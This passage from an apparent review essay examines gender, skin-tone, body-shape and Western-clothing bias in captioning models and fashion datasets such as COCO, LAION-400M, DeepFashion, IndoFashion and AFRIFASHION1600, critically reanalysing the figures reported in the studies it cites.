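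BioPro's results are weaker than they look because COCO has three times as many clear images as unclear ones. At the rates in the table, using BioPro with LLaVA-NeXT on all of COCO's hand-labelled images would remove gendered words from about 120 captions of unclear images and about 920 captions of clear ones. For LLaVA-1.5, the numbers would be about 450 and 1,240. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to guess a person's gender wrongly than to leave it out.

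### Example captions in the prompt

A user can show a vision-language model a few captioned pictures before asking it to caption a new one. The model then imitates the style of the examples without further training. Xiang and colleagues found that the model can also pick up a gender bias from these examples.

The six models received up to eight examples from COCO that showed only men, only women, or both. Examples of one gender tended to raise the error rate for the other. Phi-3.5-vision named the wrong gender for 2.25 per cent of the women after eight examples of men, and for 0.79 per cent after eight examples of women. Five of the six models showed this pattern in captioning. The exception was Qwen3-VL, which made few errors with any examples.

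The effect was much larger when the models had to choose between "his" and "her" for people at work. Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5 per cent of the women after seeing examples of men, and for 9.7 per cent after seeing examples of women. The effect may be larger here than in captioning partly because captions can use neutral words, which this test did not allow. In a third task, answering questions about pictures, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference.

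Developers often choose the examples to show a model automatically, by searching for pictures similar to the new one. Xiang and colleagues searched a collection with twice as many men as women, so this method mostly found pictures of men. With these examples, Phi-3.5-vision was at least as biased against women as it was with examples of men only. A dataset can therefore affect a model that never trained on it, by supplying the examples.

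The usual quality scores do not show the bias. With eight random examples, Phi-3.5-vision's BLEU score rose from 0.19 to 0.36 because its captions became shorter and more like COCO's. The score was almost the same whether the examples showed men or women, even though the direction of the bias differed.

### Objects that still affect the choice of gender

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether particular objects make captioning models more likely to use male or female words. For each of 79 objects, they used an image-matching model to find the 50 COCO pictures that best matched the object, then hid the matching part of each picture. They measured how much hiding it changed the total probability of male words minus that of female words. They ignored captions with no gendered words.

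Researchers tested ten models, from older ones trained on COCO to LLaVA and GPT-4o, and listed the 20 objects that most pushed each model towards male words and the 20 that most pushed it towards female words. Ties were on the male list for nine models and toasters for eight. Cakes were on the female list for seven models, and hair dryers, teddy bears, carrots and umbrellas for six each.

If the lists were random, one or two objects would appear on six or more of the ten, but probably none would appear on eight. The result for ties is therefore hard to explain by chance, while the results for carrots and umbrellas are less certain. Ties, hair dryers and teddy bears also predicted gender labels in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*.

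All ten models captioned the same pictures, so their results are not ten independent tests. Hiding a tie also hides part of a man's shirt and chest, which removes evidence about the person as well as the object. Tokas and colleagues checked their method on classifiers by hiding objects along their outlines, and the two rankings agreed only modestly, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 on COCO pictures. The lists rank the objects but don't show how often one changes "woman" to "man" in a finished caption.

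These studies do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. The only closed model that Xiang, Lin, Tokas and their colleagues tested was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

### Predicting a model's bias from its data

Many newer models learn from collections of web images and text that are much larger than COCO. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in one such collection of about 400 million images. They used software to find nearly 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to label, and trained classifiers to judge each person's apparent gender and ethnicity. The gender classifier was right 95 per cent of the time on PHASE, a smaller collection with demographic labels for the people in its images.

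Of the people in LAION-400M, 42 per cent were labelled male, 35 per cent female, and the rest unclear or mixed. That is 1.2 men for every woman, which is closer to balance than the two men for every woman in COCO's hand labels. But in pictures whose text contains a word related to crime, the share of men is 57 per cent higher than in the collection as a whole, and the share of people who appear Middle Eastern is about three times as high. The ethnicity labels are less reliable than the gender labels, since two human annotators often disagreed about them.

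Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether the data predict what a model learns. For more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in pictures whose text contained the word, leaving out pictures that showed both genders. They compared this with how closely CLIP, the image-and-text model, associates the word with pictures of women rather than men:

association = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

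A linear fit to the data explained between 57 and 71 per cent of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on which pictures represented men and women. Stable Diffusion learned from a collection similar to LAION-400M but larger. The share of women in LAION-400M explained about 64 per cent of the variation in the share of women in the pictures Stable Diffusion generated.

This is much better evidence that bias comes from the data than finding the same stereotype in both a dataset and a model. It does not cover captioning models, and the results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

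These percentages also don't measure how much of a model's bias comes from its data and how much the model adds. A model that doubled the skew of every word would still fit a straight line perfectly. Researchers would need the slope of the line as well as the fit to measure amplification. The slope would be easy to interpret for Stable Diffusion, because bias in both the data and the pictures is measured as the share of women.

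## Gender, skin tone and body type in DeepFashion

Researchers have examined the people in DeepFashion far less closely than those in COCO. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who trained image generators on the dataset and noted that most of the people in it, or in the generated pictures, were white women. The one detailed measurement is of skin tone, and it covers only the pictures from Forever 21.

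In *GELDA*, Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan (2023) built a tool that uses a language model to identify which attributes matter for a given kind of picture, then uses image models to label them. They specified DeepFashion's subject as clothing items, so the tool's audit covered material, fit and style but not the people wearing the clothes.

### What DeepFashion's users report

In *InsetGAN for Full-Body Image Generation*, Frühstück, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained a generator on 10,145 full-length pictures from DeepFashion. They put the ratio of women to men in the dataset at "around 9:1" and add that the same models appear repeatedly. They also consider its range of ages, ethnicities and body shapes unrepresentative of the real population. Their generator mostly produced images of young white women.

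The ratio is an estimate, and no supporting count is described. The in-shop benchmark separates men's and women's clothes, so a rough count by department would be easy. Repeated models matter too, because thousands of pictures may show only a few different men.

Frühstück and colleagues also looked for a more diverse dataset and bought one from a vendor in East Asia. It again contained too many young women, this time Asian and mostly slim, and the generator they trained on it made more mistakes in the faces of people of other ethnicities.

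Cheong, Mustafa and Gilbert (2022), in *KPE*, describe DeepFashion similarly, saying that men are "a tiny fraction" and the rest are white women with long hair. Their generator takes a sentence and a pose, given as the positions of 25 points on the body. They gave it the sentence "a man wore blue shirt" with four different poses. Two neutral poses produced convincing men, but two poses that only women adopt in the dataset produced figures that looked feminine.

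Cheong and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate the points with gender because they reveal body proportions as well as posture. This is plausible, since the positions of similar points also helped a classifier predict gender labels in COCO. Four poses are enough to show that the error can happen, but too few to show how often it does.

They used only in-shop pictures, so their description covers Forever 21's models and not the people on Mogujie.

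### Measuring skin tone

In *Recommendation or Discrimination?* (2019), Khaziev, Casavant and colleagues at True Fit, a fashion technology company, measured skin tone in 51,740 in-shop pictures. They wanted to know whether a visual search engine matches the person in a picture instead of the garment.

They first had to find the skin. Public fashion datasets either had no skin labels or had inaccurate outlines, so they trained a network on private catalogue pictures to decide whether each pixel showed skin. They then converted the colours to CIELAB, a system in which *L*\* stands for lightness, from 0 to 100, and *b*\* runs from blue to yellow. From these two values they calculated the individual typology angle (ITA), a measure of skin tone from dermatology:

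ITA = (180 / π) × arctan((*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*)

A higher angle means lighter skin. If *b*\* is 15, for example, skin with a lightness of 70 has an ITA of 53 degrees and skin with a lightness of 45 has an ITA of −18 degrees. Khaziev and colleagues used each picture's median ITA to sort it into one of six classes, from ST1 (darkest) to ST6 (lightest). This order is the reverse of the Fitzpatrick scale, which Dora Zhao's team used for COCO.

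The table gives their counts and the risk ratios from their search experiment. The last column is each risk ratio multiplied by the class's share of the catalogue.

| Class | Pictures | Share of catalogue | Risk ratio | Share of results for queries in the same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST1 (darkest) | 234 | 0.45% | 8.41 | 3.8% |
| ST2 | 1,963 | 3.8% | 2.79 | 10.6% |
| ST3 | 5,904 | 11.4% | 1.54 | 17.6% |
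| ST4 | 13,121 | 25.4% | 1.15 | 29.2% |
| ST5 | 21,123 | 40.8% | 1.10 | 44.9% |
| ST6 (lightest) | 9,395 | 18.2% | 1.38 | 25.1% |

Khaziev and colleagues put the darkest class at 0.4 per cent and the three lightest classes together at 83 per cent. The second figure is 84 per cent by their own counts, so they seem to have rounded down.

ITA measures the colour of skin in a picture, which also depends on lighting, shadow and make-up. In six pictures of the same model, it ranged from −33 to 13, which covers the three darkest classes. Errors of this size have little effect on the broad finding that most of the pictures show light skin. But they could substantially change the count of 234 pictures in the darkest class, ST1, because ST2 has eight times as many pictures and a small change in lighting could move some of them into ST1. The researchers also point out that ITA does not identify anyone's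 race.

### Skin tone in search results

Lepage, Mary and Picard (2023) observe in *LRVS-Fashion* that two fashion pictures can be alike in colour, pattern or style, or because they show the same person. To test whether skin tone affects search results, Khaziev and colleagues used each picture as a query and retrieved the six most similar pictures. They measured similarity with a ResNet trained on ImageNet, so the experiment tests a search engine with DeepFashion as its catalogue, not a model trained on DeepFashion.

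For each class, the risk ratio is

(share of the class among results for queries in that class) / (share of the class in the catalogue).

A ratio of 1 means that the skin tone in the query makes no difference. The ratio of 8.41 for the darkest class (95 per cent confidence interval 6.54 to 10.8) corresponds to an increase from 0.45 to only 3.8 per cent. More than 96 per cent of the results for these queries still showed a lighter tone. Rare classes can reach much higher ratios than common ones because the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the class's share. This limit is about 220 for ST1 and 2.4 for ST5. In percentage points, the lightest class gained twice as much as the darkest.

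Repeated views of the same product may inflate the ratio further. The in-shop benchmark has between six and seven pictures per item, by MMLab's figures, and the researchers do not report excluding other pictures of the garment in the query. These pictures count as correct results and usually show the same model. The 234 queries in the darkest class returned 1,404 results, and about 53 were also in that class, compared with about 6 expected by chance. One extra view of the same garment for every five queries would explain the whole difference.

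The type of garment could have a similar effect. If darker-skinned models appeared more often in menswear, for instance, a search that matched only clothes would still return more of them for a menswear query.

Khaziev and colleagues reduced both problems in a second test using 1,812 front views of women's dresses. The ratio for ST3 was 1.51 (interval 1.27 to 1.81), almost the same as the 1.54 in the full catalogue. This result is the best evidence that the search responds to skin tone, or to something that accompanies it, such as dim lighting. The ratio for ST2 was 2.01, but its interval was wide (0.97 to 4.19) because there were only 30 queries. The test is useless for ST1 because only two dress pictures fall in that class.

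The researchers had also simulated how many pictures such a test needs. Their overall test could reliably detect a 20 per cent deviation with about 400 to 600 pictures, but tests of individual classes needed more, especially for rare skin tones. The simulation assumed that 5 per cent of pictures were in the darkest class, 11 times DeepFashion's actual share.

They say that removing skin pixels before the search or using a network trained on fashion considerably reduced the bias, but they give no figures.

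### How chatbots assign gender to people in fashion pictures

Clothes may also influence the gender that a model mentions in a caption. In *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025) asked three chatbots to describe, in Spanish, the people in 50 fashion pictures. The pictures came from a different collection of mostly Western-style clothes, half from its "men" category and half from its "women" category. Each chatbot described each picture twice, producing 300 captions. If only one of a chatbot's two captions for a picture mentioned a gender, the researchers counted that gender.

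| Chatbot | Gender matched the category | Gender did not match | No gender mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Copilot | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Grok | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Copilot's results are not directly comparable with those of GPT-4o and Grok. The researchers asked those two models to describe "the person", but Copilot consistently wrote gender-neutral captions in response to that wording, so they asked it to describe "the man or woman" instead. Copilot still wrote gender-neutral captions for half of the pictures, and did so more often for women (64 per cent) than for men (36 per cent). All three of its errors concerned men.

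Annotators also judged whether each person's clothes, hair, shoes and accessories fitted a gender stereotype. In 43 pictures, these fitted the stereotype for the person's own category, and GPT-4o and Grok each named the right gender for 95 per cent of those pictures. In four pictures, the items fitted the stereotype for the other gender. Of the three chatbots' 12 results for those four pictures, one was right, two were wrong and nine were neutral.

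One would expect this if the chatbots relied on clothes and hair, but four pictures are too few to measure the effect. Villalba-Osés and colleagues also conclude that Grok assigns gender even when the cues are unclear, but the evidence for this is weak. Grok stayed neutral for three of the four pictures that went against stereotype. It was right about all three pictures in which the annotators saw no stereotype, but in those the face or build may have been enough to identify the person's gender.

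### Who appears in virtual try-on benchmarks

Virtual try-on software generates a picture of a shopper wearing a garment from a shop. Its test sets show how researchers now choose the people in fashion images. *Oxygen-TryOn* (2026) names DressCode and VITON-HD as the standard benchmarks. *VTONQA* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that VITON-HD shows only women, from the front and with a focus on the upper body, while DressCode includes both men and women. Testing on VITON-HD alone therefore doesn't measure how well a system works for men.

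Some benchmarks from 2026 select people more deliberately. In *Tstars-Tryon 1.0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 11 kinds of tag to choose people for a benchmark at Alibaba, the Chinese retail company. Of these people, 74.9 per cent are women and 25.1 per cent are men. Young people make up 85 per cent, and the rest include children and older people. To protect privacy, the team replaced faces with licensed ones of similar skin tone, gender and age.

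Wei and colleagues collected pictures of 184 people and reported results for nine groups: Black, white and Asian people, children, young people, elderly people, pregnant women, men and women. Forty volunteers rated 8,132 pictures from 11 try-on systems, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The average score for overall quality across the 11 systems was 50.4 for pictures of Black people, 50.3 for white people, 49.9 for Asian people, 49.8 for men and 49.7 for women. Pictures of children had the lowest average, at 48.5.

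These differences are small, and the choice of system mattered far more, with overall scores ranging from 26 to 66. But the volunteers rated quality, so a system that lightened people's skin could still have scored well.

Another benchmark, in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), labels the garment in each of 700 test pairs as masculine, feminine or unisex, regardless of who is wearing it. The labels let researchers test how well a system puts a man in a feminine garment, which Alibaba's benchmark can't test because it pairs people only with clothes for their own gender. The labels are meant to reflect cut and silhouette rather than cultural convention, but calling a cut feminine seems to depend on convention.

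Other disclosures are too vague to check. The ethics statement in *Enhancing Virtual Try-On with Synthetic Pairs and Error-Aware Noise Scheduling* (2025) mentions an effort to include diverse body types, skin tones and ethnicities, and says biases may remain, but gives no numbers.

### Whether a female majority is a bias

A shop that sells more clothes for women than for men will publish more pictures of women. The Alibaba team describes its three-to-one ratio of women to men as consistent with real use. If that is right, the market can explain a female majority, but perhaps not one as large as DeepFashion's, where men make up about a tenth of the people rather than a quarter. The comparison is loose because Alibaba's shoppers in 2026 may differ from Forever 21's a decade earlier, and Forever 21 may have sold nine women's garments for every men's one.

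The collectors' choice of garments also affects the ratio. *African Gender Classification Using Clothing Identification Via Deep Learning* (2025) describes a set of 1,600 pictures of African clothes, 62.5 per cent of them labelled "female". Every African blouse in the rows it prints has that label, so the balance may depend mostly on which garments the collectors included.

Whether the imbalance is a problem depends on how the dataset is used. For a search engine that covers one shop's stock, nine pictures of women to one of men may accurately reflect what the shop sells. But for a generator that is supposed to draw anyone, the same ratio leaves too few examples of men, whatever the reason for it. The feminine figures that Cheong and colleagues got when they asked for a man are a likely result.

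The market is a much weaker explanation for skin tone. A shop's product range affects how many women's garments it photographs, but the shop chooses the models. DeepFashion may still be typical of the industry, in which case it would accurately reflect whom fashion companies hire, though not necessarily who buys clothes. Khaziev and colleagues cite an analysis of *Vogue* covers that found more models of colour in recent years but very few with darker skin.

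### What is missing on body shape

There is even less evidence about body shape. Frühstück and colleagues say that DeepFashion's range of body shapes is unrepresentative, but their more specific remark, that most of the people are slender, is about the dataset they bought. DeepFashion's categories and attributes describe garments, not the wearer's height, weight or size. Measuring shape from the pictures would be harder than measuring skin tone, because loose clothes hide the body.

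Chen, Lim and colleagues (2024) report in *SiCo* that developers often train try-on models on pictures of mostly slim people. In their experiments, the image generator Stable Diffusion tended to make users look slimmer or more muscular, though they do not say how often. They corrected this by making the generator follow the outline of the user's body. Without this correction, a shopper may order a dress that looks good only on the slimmer version. *OpenVTON-Bench* (2026) also lists unrealistic presentation of bodies among the risks of try-on technology.

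In *CURVTON-205K*, Bartaula, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to get more variety by generating pictures of people instead of photographing them. For each of 41,000 pictures, they drew attributes at random from lists that included body shape, ethnic and cultural style, and visible disabilities. A language model turned the attributes into a description, and an image generator made the picture from it.

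Bartaula and colleagues report a body-shape variance of 0.89, compared with 0.54 for VITON-HD and 0.76 for DressCode. But their measure may also respond to pose. They edited pictures of the same people into easy, medium and hard versions by changing the pose, the viewpoint and what hides the body. The variance was 0.62 for the easy versions, below DressCode's, and 1.02 for the hard ones. They also warn against reading their analysis as an assessment of demographic or cultural fairness.

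Choosing attributes at random also does not ensure that they are independent in the generated images. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested three image generators and found that skin tone depended on other parts of the description as well as on the tone requested. People with braided hair tended to have darker skin, and pale people tended to appear in cold places. Researchers therefore have to measure the images, not just the prompts, to find out who is in a synthetic dataset.

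## Western clothing in fashion datasets and tests with African and Indian dress

DeepFashion's list of garments comes from online retailers' catalogues. It includes jeggings, cutoffs and sweatshorts, but not the sari, the kurta (a long, loose South Asian shirt) or the agbada (a flowing West African robe).

### The garments DeepFashion names

Pinto Diaz's thesis on recognising rare garments lists the 46 DeepFashion categories used in its experiments. Several of the names, such as kimono, caftan, sarong, poncho and jodhpurs, come from outside Europe or refer to non-European dress. But Western shops use these words too, and what they call a kimono is often a loose, open jacket. The labels are therefore weak evidence that the dataset contains Japanese or Malay dress.

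Zakizadeh, Sasdelli and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Annotation of DeepFashion Images for Fine-grained Attribute Recognition*, found that 35 of DeepFashion's 50 categories had a few hundred images or fewer. Only nine had the roughly 6,000 images that their model needed: dress, tee, blouse, shorts, tank, skirt, cardigan, sweater and top. Those nine have 152,789 images in total, including 50,837 of dresses.

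Researchers who clean the dataset usually merge or drop the small categories, which are likely to include non-Western garments. Zakizadeh and colleagues kept only the nine large categories, and within each they dropped any attribute that applied to fewer than about 2 per cent of the images. Under that rule, a label for an African print would have to apply to about 1,000 dress images to be kept.

Merging or removing rare clothing categories can raise a model's test scores. In *Improving DeepFashion Dataset Classification Accuracy with StyleGAN2-ADA*, Moleikaitytė and Paulauskas did this with the rarest categories, the smallest of which (coverup) had 17 images. The share of test images for which the right category was among the model's first three guesses rose from 92.59 to 93.36 per cent. Part of the gain may come from having fewer categories to choose from. Generating extra images for the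 smaller remaining categories raised the figure only to 93.44 per cent, and it could not add garments for which the dataset had never had a category.

*Fashion130K* (2026), a dataset for generating pictures of outfits, has 203 second-level categories, about four times as many as DeepFashion. The longer list leaves more room for non-Western clothes, but whether it includes any depends on what the shops sell.

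The category list doesn't show how many non-Western clothes are in DeepFashion's images. Annotators could give each image only one category, so a sari would have been labeled a "dress" or left unlabeled. *Neural Fashion Image Captioning* (Hacheme and Sayouti, 2021) states that DeepFashion and similar datasets contain almost only Western clothing, and *IndoFashion* (Rajput and Aneja, 2021) states that DeepFashion has no ethnic clothes. Both descriptions are consistent with the category list, but neither paper gives a count.

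"Western" is also a loose term. People in Lagos and Mumbai wear jeans and T-shirts too, so even a representative collection of the world's clothes would include many of them.

### Which shops end up in a dataset

The choice of shops can bias a fashion dataset, as it does in LRVS-Fashion, a search dataset with about 842,000 pictures of 272,000 products. Lepage and colleagues report that 14 of its 22 retailers are from the European Union, seven from the United States and one from Russia. They conclude that it reproduces the biases of the European and American fashion industries in the ethnicity and gender of the models. It presumably reproduces their biases in clothing too. The dataset's categories are broad enough for almost any garment (a sari would fit under "whole body"), but it will contain few saris if few of the shops stock them.

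Lepage and colleagues started from LAION-5B, a huge collection of links to web images, and kept the sites of well-known fashion retailers. They then used the product numbers in the web addresses to group pictures of the same item. They did not set out to find Western shops, but this method favours large companies with orderly online catalogues.

Much African fashion reaches customers without appearing in shop catalogues. Oyewusi, Adekanmbi and colleagues (2021), in *AFRIFASHION1600*, point out that many people have a tailor make their clothes for a particular occasion. Malobola, Rostamzadeh and Mohamed (2022), in *se-Shweshwe Inspired Fashion Generation*, cite a figure of 70 per cent for the share of South Africa's cultural fashion businesses that are informal. A program that collects pictures from catalogues will miss most of these clothes.

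A retailer's location is only a rough guide to what it sells. Mogujie, one of DeepFashion's two main sources, is a Chinese site, but Chinese shops also sell many jeans and hoodies.

### Training on Western and African pictures

Hacheme and Sayouti tested how well a captioning model trained on DeepFashion describes African clothes. They collected 15,716 pictures from Pinterest and Afrikrea, an online marketplace for African fashion and crafts, and named the dataset InFashAIv1. They kept 8,842 that showed one person and removed the backgrounds. For Western clothes, they used the 78,979 pictures in DeepFashion's benchmark for generating fashion images.

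Volunteers labelled the African pictures, and Hacheme and Sayouti turned the labels for both sets into captions with one template:

the [gender] is wearing a/an [style] [colour] [sleeve type] [garment type]

One resulting caption is "the lady is wearing an African multicolor long-sleeved dress". The style in these captions is always "African" or "Western". African style is defined as any outfit made of African fabric or inspired by traditional African garments.

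They trained the same model on four mixes of pictures and tested each version on pictures not used in training. The table gives BLEU and F1 scores, and the first four rows show the results for African pictures.

| Training pictures | BLEU | Gender F1 | Colour F1 | Sleeve F1 | Garment type F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western (70,287) | 0.356 | 0.848 | 0.229 | 0.635 | 0.199 |
| African (7,802) | 0.474 | 0.911 | 0.072 | 0.492 | 0.211 |
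| Western and half the African | 0.526 | 0.910 | 0.287 | 0.695 | 0.338 |
| Western and African | 0.530 | 0.912 | 0.296 | 0.689 | 0.354 |
| Western and African, tested on Western pictures | 0.663 | 0.984 | 0.732 | 0.838 | 0.552 |

F1 combines precision and recall. For the label "skirt", precision is the share of the model's "skirt" captions that are right, and recall is the share of actual skirts that it calls skirts. Then

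F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a test has 60 skirts and a model writes "skirt" 50 times, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.55. Hacheme and Sayouti averaged the scores across each attribute's labels, giving common labels more weight.

The BLEU scores exaggerate how badly the Western-trained model does. It has never seen the word "African" in a caption, so it calls every outfit Western. Even if it described the dress above perfectly in every other way, as "the lady is wearing a Western multicolor long-sleeved dress", it would score only 0.43. Standard BLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words, and here 7 of 9 single words match, 5 of 8 pairs, 3 of 7 triples and 1 of 6 sequences of four. The score is the fourth root of the product of these fractions. The model's actual score of 0.356 is not far below 0.43, so much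 of its shortfall may come from this one word.

The F1 scores for the other attributes do not have this problem and are better evidence. The Western-trained model scored 0.559 for garment type on Western pictures but 0.199 on African ones. Its score for gender fell from 0.986 to 0.848, so the gender cues it had learned from DeepFashion were less reliable for African clothes.

Training on African pictures alone raised the score for garment type only to 0.211, and it gave much worse results than Western training for colour and sleeves. One reason may be that the African-only model had far less training. Every model went through its pictures five times in batches of 50, which comes to about 780 updates for the African-only model and 7,000 for the Western-only one. Hacheme and Sayouti had also chosen their settings to help the model carry over what it learned from Western pictures. The experiment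 therefore can't separate the effect of clothing style from that of the number of pictures. A model trained on 7,802 Western pictures would have made a fairer comparison.

The mixed training sets gave the clearest result. Adding African pictures to the Western ones raised the score for garment type from 0.199 to 0.354, and half of the African pictures produced about 90 per cent of that gain. On Western pictures, the score for garment type fell only from 0.559 to 0.552 and the score for sleeves from 0.864 to 0.838, while the score for colour rose slightly. A few thousand pictures can therefore help considerably, even when they make up only 5 per cent of the training set.

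Using all the training pictures did not close the gap. The score for colour was still 0.296 on African pictures and 0.732 on Western ones. More African pictures might help, but the labels could also be part of the problem. Hacheme and Sayouti suspect that the volunteers made errors, and the colour of a boldly patterned fabric is harder to name than that of a plain T-shirt.

### Datasets of Indian and African clothes

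Other researchers built datasets for clothes that DeepFashion leaves out. Their sizes differ enormously:

| Dataset | Images | Contents | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndoFashion | 106,166 | 15 classes of Indian clothes and shoes | Indian shopping sites, Google Images |
| InFashAIv1 | 15,716 | African-style outfits with titles, and some prices and descriptions | Pinterest, Afrikrea |
| AFRIFASHION1600 | 1,600 | 8 classes of African clothes | Google Images, fashion blogs |
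| Shweshwe collection | 500 | Clothes, mostly dresses, in one Southern African fabric, with sketches | Image search |

Rajput and Aneja needed only 25 hours to collect, clean and organise IndoFashion, because sites such as Flipkart and Myntra had already sorted the pictures by type of garment. At least by 2021, then, a shortage of pictures was no longer a good reason to leave out Indian clothes. The African datasets are much smaller, which supports Hacheme and Sayouti's explanation that Africa has fewer fashion sites suitable for automatic collection.

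Eleven of IndoFashion's classes are for women, including sarees, lehengas (long skirts) and dupattas (shawls). Four are for men, including sherwanis (long coats) and Nehru jackets. The best model classified 88.43 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. The same kind of model trained on a tenth of the training pictures classified 79.65 per cent correctly.

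The model often confused women's kurtas with gowns, and men's mojaris, a type of shoe, with women's mojaris. The second mistake happens because the classes separate mojaris by gender, even though the men's and women's shoes look alike.

Rajput and Aneja also write that models trained on standard clothing datasets "fail miserably" on ethnic outfits. Their experiments do not test this, because they trained every model on IndoFashion. Hacheme and Sayouti's results for garment type support the claim better, although they concern African clothes.

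The AFRIFASHION1600 dataset comes from Data Science Nigeria in Lagos. Its classes include the agbada, the gele (a woman's head tie) and the wrapper and blouse. Oyewusi and colleagues removed the backgrounds and the wearers' skin from the pictures. A small network trained only on these pictures scored 40 out of 100, while seven networks pretrained on ImageNet, a general photograph collection, scored between 66 and 84.

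Pretraining on other pictures therefore helped a great deal, as it did in the InFashAI experiment. The test had only 160 pictures, so the ranking of the best networks means little. A score of 84 has a margin of error of almost six points either way, and three of the networks scored between 83 and 85.

Malobola and colleagues wanted to help designers rather than classify clothes. Shweshwe is a printed cotton that people in Southern Africa wear at weddings and other ceremonies, and in modern fashion. Many of the businesses that sew it are tiny, and sample garments are expensive to make. A realistic picture generated from a sketch could let a designer win an order before making a sample.

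The researchers found 640 photographs through searches such as "Basotho traditional dress", and kept 500 after discarding duplicates and unusable pictures. They removed faces and backgrounds, and used software to turn each photograph into a pencil sketch. They then trained a generator on 400 pairs of sketches and photographs to turn the sketches back into photographs.

Malobola and colleagues used a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones to compare training settings. They show examples of the output but do not report a test with designers. Their sketches came from photographs of finished dresses, so they may follow the folds and patterns more closely than a designer's drawing would, and results with designers' drawings could be worse.

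*AFRIFASHION40000*, by Oyewusi, Adekanmbi and colleagues, follows up the 1,600 photographs with 40,000 synthetic images in eight classes. *AFRIGAN*, by Oyewusi and Adekanmbi, presents a publicly available generator of African styles. A generator trained only on a small set of photographs adds new combinations of colours and shapes but no garments missing from those photographs.

These datasets are still not well known. *African Gender Classification Using Clothing Identification Via Deep Learning* (2025) calls AFRIFASHION1600 the only notable dataset of contemporary African fashion, although its references include the paper that introduced InFashAIv1, a dataset almost ten times as large.

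### Predicting gender from African clothes

That paper, by Samuel Ozechi, uses AFRIFASHION1600 to predict whether clothes belong to a man or a woman. Ozechi argues that this could complement face recognition when a face is blurred, distant or partly hidden. He expects African dress to suit the task because few traditional garments are unisex and because, in his view, most African cultures recognise only two genders.

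The model classified about 87 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Always answering "female" would have been correct for 62.5 per cent. The model misclassified 7 of the 100 pictures labelled female and 13 of the 60 labelled male.

But the gender labels seem to come from the garments rather than the people wearing them. Oyewusi and colleagues define several of their classes by gender, such as the African shirt, a top worn by men, and the gele, a women's head tie. Five of the eight classes, or 62.5 per cent, are women's clothes, and Ozechi labelled the same share of pictures female. If all the pictures in each class received the same gender label, the model learned to tell one group of garments from another.

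A woman in an agbada would then be labelled "male", and the test would count "male" as the right answer. The accuracy figure does not measure how often the method would misgender people whose clothes do not match the categories for their gender, and it is most likely to misgender these people. A dataset made to improve the visibility of African fashion can therefore still pass on gender stereotypes.

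### One label for many kinds of dress

A class called "African" or "ethnic" can itself be a stereotype. Under Hacheme and Sayouti's definition, Ghanaian, Ethiopian and South African outfits all have the same style, while a Nigerian designer's plain trousers would probably count as Western. A model trained on these captions learns to treat African clothing as a single style, and a generator trained on them might produce the same bright prints whenever someone asks for African clothes.

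The captions at least name both styles, so they do not treat Western clothes as a default that needs no mention, and they avoid the kind of marking found in COCO and Flickr30K captions.

The model may also have learned to recognise the source of a picture rather than the style of the clothes. When trained on both African and Western pictures, it had an F1 score of 0.994 for style on the African ones. But all the African pictures came from Pinterest and Afrikrea, and all the Western ones came from DeepFashion, so the model could have told them apart by lighting, image quality or traces of the removed backgrounds. A test with Western clothes from Pinterest would help to settle this.

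Researchers also disagree about which clothes count as "ethnic". Rajput and Aneja criticise one earlier Indian dataset for including men's suits and jackets as ethnic wear and another for including T-shirts. Yet their own classes include gowns and palazzo trousers, and one class combines leggings with the salwar, a traditional type of trouser.

Broad classes are more practical for small datasets, which cannot support many narrow ones. Splitting InFashAI's 7,802 training pictures among dozens of regional styles would leave very few for each. But AFRIFASHION1600 shows that even a much smaller dataset can name specific garments. Naming can be difficult because the same garment may have several names. The gele is called a duku in Malawi and Ghana, and the agbada is also known as a grand boubou. A dataset could record several names for each garment, which would be more informative than the label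 "African" and would help people find the garment under the name they use.

### Who may use traditional designs

Adding more traditional clothes to datasets also raises the question of who benefits. Malobola and colleagues describe cultural appropriation as taking traditional knowledge out of context, or putting another culture's knowledge to new uses. They consider it more harmful when a dominant group takes from a disadvantaged one. Generators could make this worse because they quickly produce large numbers of designs that lack the meaning the originals have for their wearers. The researchers call this "algorithmic cultural appropriation" and ask where it begins, but do not propose a rule.

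Shweshwe is an example of why a rule would be difficult to write. It comes from a floral Indian cotton that became popular in Europe in the 16th century. Traders brought the cloth from Europe to South Africa, where Batswana, Xhosa and Basotho people made it part of their dress. Herero women in Namibia use it too. Da Gama Textiles has made it in the Eastern Cape since 1982 and owns the rights to Three Cats, the best-known brand. No single person or people invented it, so it is not obvious who should give permission or receive payment.

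The objection is much stronger for generators than for classifiers. A shop that uses a classifier to label sarees correctly makes them easier to find, which may help the people who sell them. A company that generates shweshwe designs can compete with the small businesses that Malobola and colleagues hoped to support. Leaving the designs out of datasets also hurts those businesses, because they would then have to work with tools that handle only Western clothes.

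A Nigerian team made AFRIFASHION40000, which matters because it fits the aim of letting people represent their own culture. However, the images are openly available, so fashion companies anywhere can train on them too.

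## Where the photographs and captions come from

The places shown in COCO and Flickr30K depend largely on who uploaded pictures to Flickr, and the clothes in DeepFashion depend largely on which shops its makers chose. Critics who call the two caption datasets Western may mean that few of the photographs come from outside the West, that outsiders captioned the ones that do, or that English categories do not fit what those photographs show. These claims need different evidence and remedies. For example, adding more photographs from Nigeria would help less if people who had never been there wrote the captions.

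### Estimating where a photograph comes from

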